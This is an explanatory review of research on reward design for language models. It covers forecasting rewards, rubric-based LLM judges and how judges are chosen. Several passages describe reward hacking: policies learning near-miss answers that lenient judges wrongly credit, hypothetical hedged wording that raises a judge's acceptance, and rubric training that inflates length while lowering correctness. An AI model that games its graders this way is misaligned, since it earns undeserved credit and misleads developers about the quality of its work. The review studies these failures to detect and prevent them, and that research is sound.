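In a yes-or-no forecast, the policy decides little more than a probability, and it can reason badly and still be right about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead require the model to say in a few words what will happen and give the probability that its answer is right. One question is who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. The answer, Yulia Svyrydenko, does not appear in the question.

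The format of the training questions matters. When Chandak and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 20,000 free-form questions, its accuracy on new free-form questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions barely improved its free-form forecasts. Free-form training alone didn't help with yes-or-no questions, so the final training set adds 2,000 of those to about 52,000 free-form ones.

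### Turning news articles into questions

The free-form questions make up a dataset called OpenForesight, built from 248,321 articles that five outlets, including Forbes and the Hindustan Times, published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model, DeepSeek-v3, writes three questions from each article. Each question comes with some background, a rule for resolving it and an answer of one to three words copied from the article. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, does most of the filtering.

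| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Keep those that look forward and that the article clearly answers | 295,274 |
| Keep the best one from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or drop questions that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Drop numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Drop events from before 2024 | 52,183 |

Removing leaked answers matters most. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, and training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made Qwen3-8B a worse forecaster. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, attributes this to shortcuts the model learned from the leaked answers. Training on 10,000 questions that had gone through all the filters helped more than training on 30,000 that had only had leaked answers removed.

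Subtler hints still get past the filters, because each question comes from the article that reports the outcome. One question was who would give Harvard a week to hand over records on its exchange visitor program. The untrained model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with 95% confidence, because the articles it had read described a similar demand from her. After 800 training steps, it correctly answered Marco Rubio with 70% confidence. Its stated reason was that the question's background mentioned the Secretary of State. The model had read the question carefully, but someone forecasting in advance would not have had that background note.

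### What the model may read

Retrieval gives the model recent news to reason from. Chandak and colleagues avoid live search engines, whose results can include pages updated after the event. They search a fixed archive of about a million articles from CommonCrawl News, which stores monthly snapshots, and use only articles from at least a month before the question resolves. Adding the five most relevant passages to the prompt raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models they tried, and further passages added little. During training, they varied the number of passages at random from zero to five so that the model would learn to handle any amount of evidence.

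The one-month gap only partly protects against late reporting. Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the true dates of candidate test questions, and about 30% of the recorded dates were off by more than a month. They corrected the dates in the test set but not in the training set, because of the cost, so some training prompts may contain articles that already report the answer. The training events also run up to April 2025, the month Qwen3 was released, so its earlier training data may include some of the outcomes. Neither problem would inflate the model's results on later events.

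### A reward for an answer and a confidence

Write q for the probability the model states, and let c be 1 if its answer matches the event and 0 if it doesn't. The ordinary Brier reward, −(q − c)², has a loophole here because the model chooses which answer to be confident about. A nonsense answer with a confidence of zero gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

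S = c − (q − c)²

This comes to 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Chandak and colleagues call S their Brier score and add a second point for correctness to get the reward they train on:

R = c + S = 1 + 2q − q² if the answer matches, and −q² if it doesn't

A response also loses a point if a program can't extract the answer and the probability from it. The table shows the scores for two answers to the Ukraine question at two levels of confidence. Denys Shmyhal was the outgoing prime minister.

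| Answer | Confidence | Accuracy alone (c) | Brier-type score alone (S) | Both (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yulia Svyrydenko (right) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| Yulia Svyrydenko (right) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Denys Shmyhal (wrong) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Denys Shmyhal (wrong) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The average of S is then 2pq − q², which reaches its maximum of p² when the stated confidence q equals p. The average of R also peaks when q equals p, at p + p². Both rewards therefore encourage the model to state its confidence honestly. Both maximums also increase with p, so the model does best by giving the most likely answer.

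The log score would break this second property. If it replaced the Brier term in S, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so it would beat this answer and any other with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind works with any bounded proper scoring rule, but the log score is unbounded.

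### What each reward taught the model

Chandak and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-8B, one on accuracy alone, one on S alone and one on both, and tested them on 207 questions from July 2025. Training on accuracy alone pushed the average S below zero, which is worse than stating zero confidence every time. Training on S alone improved both accuracy and S, but accuracy rose less. The combined reward gave the highest accuracy and matched the S of the model trained on S alone.

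The model trained on S alone also answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, against 4% with the combined reward, because S barely rewards guessing on hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.01 under S, while "Unknown" earns 0. Under R, the same guess earns 0.11. The training also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a difference of 0.01 stays small and barely pushes the policy toward plausible guesses.

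"Unknown" is an honest answer, and some users might prefer it to a guess with 10% confidence. The calibration incentive was already sound without the second point for correctness, so adding that point reflects a decision that a forecaster should always name a candidate.

Using S alone seems to reduce accuracy less when the questions are easier, because low-confidence guesses matter less when the model can usually find the answer. Damani and colleagues trained models on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages. Accuracy was 63.0% when they rewarded correctness alone and 62.1% with S, while the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

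### Results on later events

The final test used 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from five outlets that supplied no training questions. The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, answered 33% of them correctly. It had a better S than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about fifteen times as large, and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but less accurate than some other large models. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside forecasting benchmark, it was the most accurate of the models compared by a wide margin. Training on the dataset also raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model outside the Qwen family, by 25 percentage points.

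Calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). This probably comes from the confidence term rather than the forecasting material, because Damani and colleagues saw a similar improvement without any forecasts. After training on HotpotQA with S, their model had an average calibration error of 0.21 on six other datasets, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after training on correctness alone.

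The evidence on logical consistency is weaker. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency between forecasts of related events, but the appendix gives 15% and 4%. The model also became worse at making its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to one.

### The same recipe against an agent that searches

Ye and colleagues repeated the OpenForecaster recipe on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, as a baseline for their system, AlphaBet. They generated 52,183 new free-form questions about events between August 2025 and February 2026, all after the model's release. They kept the combined reward and used a frozen Qwen3-4B model to judge whether each answer matched the event.

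AlphaBet needs no such judge because it trains on 1,028 Polymarket events that each have a fixed list of outcomes, and the policy assigns a probability to every outcome. The policy searches for its own articles and forecasts each event from several dates before the result. The table gives results for events between March and May 2026. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all the listed outcomes, so lower is better.

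| Model | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| With the OpenForecaster recipe | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| With AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| With AlphaBet, several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

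AlphaBet is the better system on these tests. Forecasting from several dates helped most when the result was more than two weeks away, improving the Brier score by 0.072, compared with 0.017 in the last three days.

But the comparison can't show that matching free-form answers makes a poor reward, because too much else differs. The OpenForecaster version was trained with articles chosen in advance but had to search for its own in the test, where it made fewer tool calls per forecast than the untrained model (8.3 against 12.4). AlphaBet had also trained on questions from Forecast-Dojo, the source of one of the two tests.

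The answer format put the OpenForecaster version at a further disadvantage on Forecast-Dojo. That model names one answer with one confidence, and Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes. If four outcomes have true chances of 50%, 40%, 5% and 5%, a model that correctly gives the first one 50% ends up with about 17% on each of the others, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.08. The OpenForecaster version trailed the untrained model by only 0.034.

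### How often does the matching go wrong?

When the answer is text, the event is still a label that doesn't depend on the response, but a judge has to decide whether the answer names that event, for instance whether "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" means "Geoffrey Hinton". *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) avoids this step by listing the outcomes and requiring an exact match. *WorldReasoner* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, uses a judge for text answers only as a fallback. Chandak and colleagues have a judge assess every free-form answer.

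Matching is usually much easier than judging an answer without seeing the correct one. The same group measured the difference in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), using mathematics problems that a program could also mark. They scored each model's agreement with the program on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-v3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it was given the correct answer.

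Chandak and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to judge the forecasts in training and Llama-4-Scout in testing. The two models agreed on about 97% of answers, and the researchers, reading the answers themselves, agreed with the verdicts in more than 95% of cases. A 5% error rate could still matter. If every error on the test set were a wrong answer marked correct, the true accuracy would be 28% instead of 33%, and the judge's false-positive rate would be about 7%.

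Errors in matching are more dangerous than a resolver's errors because the model's wording can affect them. The confidence term doesn't prevent this, since it rewards the model for predicting the judge's verdict. If the judge accepts an answer with probability a, the best average reward is a + a², whether or not the answer is true. Suppose that answering "a senior government minister", or joining two names with "or", raised the chance of acceptance from 10% to 30%. The best average reward would rise from 0.11 to 0.39. The model would learn to state 30% confidence, and would look perfectly calibrated when measured against the judge's verdicts.

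Several features of the system make this difficult. Each question has a single short answer and specifies its form, such as a person's full name. The model is told to answer in a few words at most, which leaves little room for hedging, and it can state a low confidence if it is unsure. The judge is told to accept only strict matches, allowing for differences such as capital letters and common aliases. Because a different judge marks the test, a trick that worked only on Qwen3-4B would not have improved the reported results. The researchers' check also included answers from the trained model, so it would probably have revealed a common trick.

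These precautions are probably enough for names of people and places, which make up about 65% of the answers. But they depend on short answers. A judge comparing a paragraph with an event would have to decide which claims count and how much vagueness to allow. Chandak and colleagues leave out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Ye and colleagues leave free-form training to future work and point out that it would require scoring equivalent answers consistently without weakening the incentive to state accurate probabilities.

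## Responses scored by a judge against written criteria

A judge that assesses a whole paragraph at once has a lot of discretion. A rubric limits that discretion by dividing the decision into separate yes-or-no criteria. Rubrics don't require an event or an exact answer to check against, so developers can use them for advice and explanations.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried this on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, using each question and a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. The models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

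### From verdicts to a reward

Write wⱼ for the weight of criterion j, and let cⱼ be 1 if the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Gunjal and colleagues weight essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3 and pitfalls at 0.9. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, instead gives mistakes negative weights. Its denominator is the sum of the positive weights only, so a perfect response still scores 1.

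One question in the medical dataset asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that a full correction takes 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose a response calculates the 780 correctly, but recommends giving all of it within four hours and mentions no risk. The table shows this response's score under the HealthBench formula, using four criteria adapted from the dataset's rubric.

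| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula correctly | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | No | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | No | 0 |
| Recommends the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | Yes | −1 |

Advice that could harm the patient earns a reward of 4/14, or about 0.29. The instructions for writing the rubrics describe an essential criterion as one a response must meet to be valid, but a response that fails it only loses that criterion's points in the weighted sum. If the other responses in the group give no dose and score 0, GRPO will make the dangerous one more likely. A developer could give zero to any response that fails an essential criterion, but this would remove the partial credit that separates weak responses from hopeless ones.

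Under standard GRPO, replacing a negatively weighted criterion with its positively weighted opposite doesn't change the advantages. Suppose the last criterion instead said "avoids recommending the full dose without mentioning the risk", with a weight of +1. Every response to the prompt would gain one point, and the denominator would rise from 14 to 15. Subtracting the group's mean cancels the added point, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the change in the denominator.

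A mismatch between a pitfall's wording and the sign of its weight is more serious. Gunjal and colleagues state that they word pitfalls positively, so that avoiding a mistake earns points. But their prompt for generating medical rubrics specifies pitfalls that begin "Does not mention" or "Recommends", with negative weights. Any pitfall that kept this wording but had a fixed weight of +0.9 would have rewarded the mistake.

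Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole rubric with its labels and combines the criteria into a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then let one fatal error determine the rating, which the weighted sum can't do. This version gave the best results overall, but it doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

### How much the rubric adds

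Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than training on a single overall rating without a rubric, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 31% gain would be a rise from 20 points to about 26. GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so a judge's preferences can't explain the improvement there. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so some of that gain may reflect its preferences.

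The 31% also combines the effects of two changes, because the baseline judge had neither a rubric nor the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues separated these effects in a further experiment, training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with the reference answer in view | 31.7% |
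| Rubric by a model that had not seen the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model that had seen the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer closed about two thirds of the gap between the plain rating and the best rubric. The weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference by only 0.3 points here, although Gunjal and colleagues describe it as significantly better. The rubric written from a reference had a clearer advantage of about four points. It also did as well as the physicians' rubric, which is encouraging for anyone who can't afford to have physicians write thousands of rubrics.

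The criteria have to be specific to the prompt. Training on four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) gave worse results. The weights seem to matter much less. In a test of rubric design, removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing pitfalls has trouble anticipating the mistakes that responses will make.

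### Which kinds of independence a rubric has

Scoring against a rubric is response grading, even when the criteria contain facts. When a criterion calls for a dose of about 150 mEq, the judge checks whether the response recommends that dose, and nobody finds out what happened to a patient who received it. If the reference answer had the dose wrong, the reward would penalise correct responses.

With a frozen judge and a fixed rubric, the reward has parameter independence. The criteria are also label-independent, but the verdicts are not. The reward lacks causal independence because the verdict is the only outcome, and the response's wording can influence it.

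Error independence is the most serious gap, since training can make whatever misleads the judge more common.

Dividing the assessment into criteria reduces random error. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) show in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that if a judge's errors on separate criteria are independent and equally variable, averaging over the rubric divides the variance of the error by (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each criterion. This factor is 10 for ten equal criteria and about 3 for three criteria weighted 5, 5 and 4. They also point out that errors shared across criteria don't average out. If the judge scores fluent prose too generously on every criterion, the average will be too generous as well.

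Bhattarai and colleagues also gave the judge information that the policy lacked. They generated about 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, answered without the source passage, while the judge could check its claims against the passage. After training, the policy also improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the documents.

### Does a better judge train a better model?

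Gunjal and colleagues found that the choice of judge matters less with a rubric. With overall ratings as the reward, the trained models scored 22.0% with Qwen-7B as the judge and 25.3% with GPT-4o-mini. With rubrics, they scored 26.7% and 27.9%.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, examined the choice of grader on a larger scale. They screened 52 models as graders and picked 12 to supply training rewards. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on legal and financial tasks from PRBench, another benchmark with expert-written rubrics.

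Plesner and colleagues used three frontier models as the standard, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. These models graded the trained policies' responses, and the researchers also compared each training judge's verdicts with the frontier models' verdicts on a fixed set of responses. They measured agreement with F1, which is high when a judge marks as met most of the criteria that the frontier model marks as met, and few others. The table gives the results for eight of the judges on the hard HealthBench tasks.

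| Training judge | F1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
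| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

A judge's agreement with the frontier models only loosely predicts how good a policy it trains. Grok 4.20 agreed with them less than GPT-OSS-20B did but trained a better policy. The gap between the two policies was wider on a mixture of hard and easier tasks, at 0.46 against 0.37.

F1 still correlates with the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on the hard tasks, at about 0.8 across the eleven judges other than Qwen3-8B. Most of that correlation comes from the weak judges. Among the eight judges with an F1 of 0.69 or more, again without Qwen3-8B, it is only about 0.4. Checking agreement is therefore a good way to reject bad judges but a poor way to choose among decent ones.

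The true correlation may also be stronger than these figures suggest. Plesner and colleagues did not repeat their runs with controlled random seeds, so they can't separate a judge's effect from random variation in training, which usually weakens a correlation. They measured agreement on the hard tasks using only 20 prompts.

The judges differ most in cost. Grading 1,000 HealthBench responses costs $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT-OSS-20B. Grading the roughly 96,000 responses in one training run would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Averaged over all three domains, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored within about 0.01 of the best policy from any judge. But Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing those results, so it may not do as well elsewhere.

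The study also never trained a policy with any of the frontier judges, because of the cost. Its finding that cheap judges are good enough therefore holds only in comparison with the other judges in the study. These included a few expensive ones, such as Grok 4.20, but nobody knows how well a policy trained with Opus as the judge would have performed.

Plesner and colleagues add that their results cover only small Qwen3 models and one GRPO setup, and that frontier models' judgments are not ground truth. The three frontier judges all agreed on 81.5% of the criteria in one sample. Two human reviewers found no errors in 50 of Opus's verdicts, which is reassuring, but the check was very small.

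The study did not test for reward hacking either. With every judge, responses on PRBench grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit. Longer answers may be more complete, or they may just give a judge more chances to find each criterion met.

### The run in which Qwen3-8B judged itself

When Qwen3-8B was both the policy and the judge, its score fell from 0.16 to 0.08 on the hard tasks and from 0.33 to 0.11 on the mixed tasks. The drop could not have been predicted from the agreement figures, since the judge's F1 of 0.76 was the same as that of Gemma 4 26B, one of the most successful judges.

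Something about Qwen3-8B as a judge seems to cause the damage, whether or not it is judging itself, since it also damaged the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter policies. Those policies may share some of its blind spots, because all three models belong to the Qwen3 family. But Qwen3 235B, a much larger model from that family with almost the same F1 as Qwen3-8B, trained all three policies well above their starting scores on the hard tasks. On the mixed tasks, it improved only the largest policy and left the other two where they started, while Qwen3-8B made those two much worse.

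Plesner and colleagues did not establish the cause. In screening, Qwen3-8B failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of criteria, more than any other judge they trained with, which might help explain it. If Qwen3-8B failed more often on long responses and those failures lowered the reward, training would have favoured short ones. That would fit the training logs, in which responses grew slowly or hardly at all, but nobody has tested this explanation.

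### Tied rewards

F1 weights every verdict equally, but GRPO learns only from differences between the total scores in a group. A judge can be right about most criteria and still give most of the responses in a group the same total. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the tie rate, the share of response pairs in a group that receive identical rewards.

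In the paper's example, six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs (53.6%) are tied. Standard GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.47 to each of the six, −0.28 to the response that scores 0.6, and −2.56 to the one that scores 0. The policy learns to avoid the worst response but not which of the six is best.

Scoring each criterion on a finer scale reduces ties. Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on Gunjal and colleagues' datasets, using two judges. Each judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and domain. Training with ratings also led to a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight where GPT-OSS-20B was the judge.

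Yet GPT-OSS-20B's ratings matched the majority verdict of three stronger models less often than its true-or-false verdicts did. A judge can therefore become less accurate by this measure and still train a slightly better policy. On HealthBench, for example, the stronger policy's score rose from 0.261 to 0.269. Breaking ties helps only if the finer differences reflect quality, because GRPO trains on noise in the scores just as it does on real differences. Ties also can't fully explain how well a reward works, since the implicit method in *Rubrics as Rewards* has only ten possible scores and still did better than the weighted sum, which usually has many more.

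Zhang and colleagues also varied how the judge works. Asking for the verdict before the written critique gave the best average score in 12 of 16 settings. They suggest that when the critique comes first, a weak judge can write a mistaken one and then follow it. Putting all the criteria into one call saves money, but it produced more ties and made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to mark criteria as met.

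### When judges prefer machine-written text

These experiments mostly measure judges against other models, so they can't reveal a preference that all the models share. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) looked for one by comparing machine-written text with experts' own. The researchers took published computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. Asked which version was better, they preferred the machine-written one in 63.5% to 84.6% of pairs, depending on the writer and the judge. When GPT-5.6 wrote a standard rubric for each section, the machine-written version scored higher every time.

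Li and colleagues trace this to the criteria. The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should contain, so text scored higher the more of the paper it covered, and expert authors lost points for what they deliberately left out. Training against such a rubric would teach a model to summarise the whole paper in every section.

To address this, they fit the rubrics to expert writing. They start with a prompt that tells a model how to write rubrics, and measure how much higher the resulting rubrics score the experts' text than a model's. Another model then uses the failures to revise the prompt and widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". In a trial with eight papers for fitting and five for checking, the gap on the checking papers went from −4.2 to +2.76 over several revisions. The revised rubrics favoured selection, economy and staying within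 the section's purpose.

They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 papers, and between rounds they made new rubrics to target the model's remaining weaknesses. They used a third set of rubrics only for testing. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the model's lowest score across the three sets rose from 8.1 to 9.6, compared with 9.4 for the best frontier model.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look. On the second set of rubrics, eight of the ten models scored higher than the human authors, including the untrained Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.6, which was also the judge, scored highest on that set. Evidently, a rubric fitted to separate experts from one model doesn't necessarily separate them from other models.

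The human evidence is limited. Li and colleagues compared sections for their own papers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of preference could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 99%. They had also designed the method, so they may have been quick to notice the faults it was built to remove.

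Meta first published the work in a September 2026 blog post. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced it with the claim that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports 38 human judgments in total, with readers preferring the trained model's stories to the untrained model's by 19 to 1. None of these judgments compared the trained model with an expert or a frontier model. Readers also did not compare the experts' original sections with the machine-written ones, so the conclusion that the judges were wrong assumes that the published version was better. That is plausible for carefully selected papers, but a blind comparison would have tested it.

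The method also worked much less well on Wikipedia articles. Novaknown reports that training raised the model's score on them from 2.7 to only 4.0, on the scale where human writing is 10, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9. Meta attributes the weaker result partly to the limits of the Qwen model used as the judge in training.

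## What models exploit in written criteria, and graders that change in response

Plesner and colleagues left open whether policies learn to exploit a cheap judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) investigates this question. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice for each subject, changing only the judge from a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) to a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded responses against the same rubrics for evaluation only.

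Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria, and the strong judge on 92.1%. Despite the weak judge's high agreement rate, roughly a third of the credit it gave was undeserved, because it wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria and the untrained policy met only about a quarter of them.

### Measuring undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated the policy every 25 training steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

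exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one weighted 3, the rate is 30%. A criterion doesn't count toward the rate if even one panel member accepts it, so the rate probably understates the problem.

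Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With the weak judge in medicine, the rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

The rate would also rise if real progress slowed while the judge kept making errors at the same pace, which probably happened to some extent. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and then stalled. But the weak judge's score kept rising, so the policy was still learning new ways to earn credit.

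The panel is also an imperfect reference. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement, while the strong judge scored 80 and the weak judge about 75. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks that a program can check exactly. It trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately degraded checkers and scored every response with the exact checker as well. In every replication, training on one over-generous checker led to lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them.

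HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, gave Mahmoud and colleagues another outside test of the medical policies.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost 25% of its earlier gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is about 19%. A developer watching only the training reward would have seen no reason to stop.

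They also propose a way to find the stopping point without a panel. At each checkpoint, they sample ten responses with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses are under the policy when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to produce the same kind of response without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

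In the same measurement, the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in its prompt. That was about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without seeing the rubric.

### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case, and grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below illustrate these kinds using the sodium bicarbonate question from the previous section.

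| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a first dose and follow-up blood tests, and the response gives only the dose. |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a reason for the partial dose. The response says only to correct the acidity cautiously, and the judge infers the reason. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires about 150 mEq over four hours, and the response says to give bicarbonate in divided doses. |

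The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policies produced more and more of the near misses that judges already tended to accept, and apparently didn't discover any unusual trick. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent many of the errors in the first row, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't try it.

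### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the responses had changed.

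| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The cause seems to be that the rubrics mostly reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the response to be correct or to leave something out carried only 8.6%. By the end of training, responses met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second, down from 51.6%. Responses also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

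A better judge can't fix this, because the reward doesn't measure the missing qualities. Suppose a rubric lists ten facts of equal weight. One response covers six of them briefly and without error, so it scores 0.6. Another covers eight at three times the length and adds three false claims that no criterion addresses, so it scores 0.8. Both scores are correct under the rubric, and GRPO will reinforce the second response. A weak judge might have given that response 0.9 by crediting a ninth fact that wasn't there. A better judge would remove the extra 0.1, but the worse response would still score higher.

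A rubric is hard to make complete because its writer can't foresee every mistake a response might contain. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many of them, but the judge has to find the errors without help. Giving such criteria more weight is an obvious remedy, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work.

A stronger judge still reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated by GPT-5.4, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

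However, the comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral. The panel's instructions were to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises what the training had encouraged, so the 78.4% might be lower with other instructions. On HealthBench prompts, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

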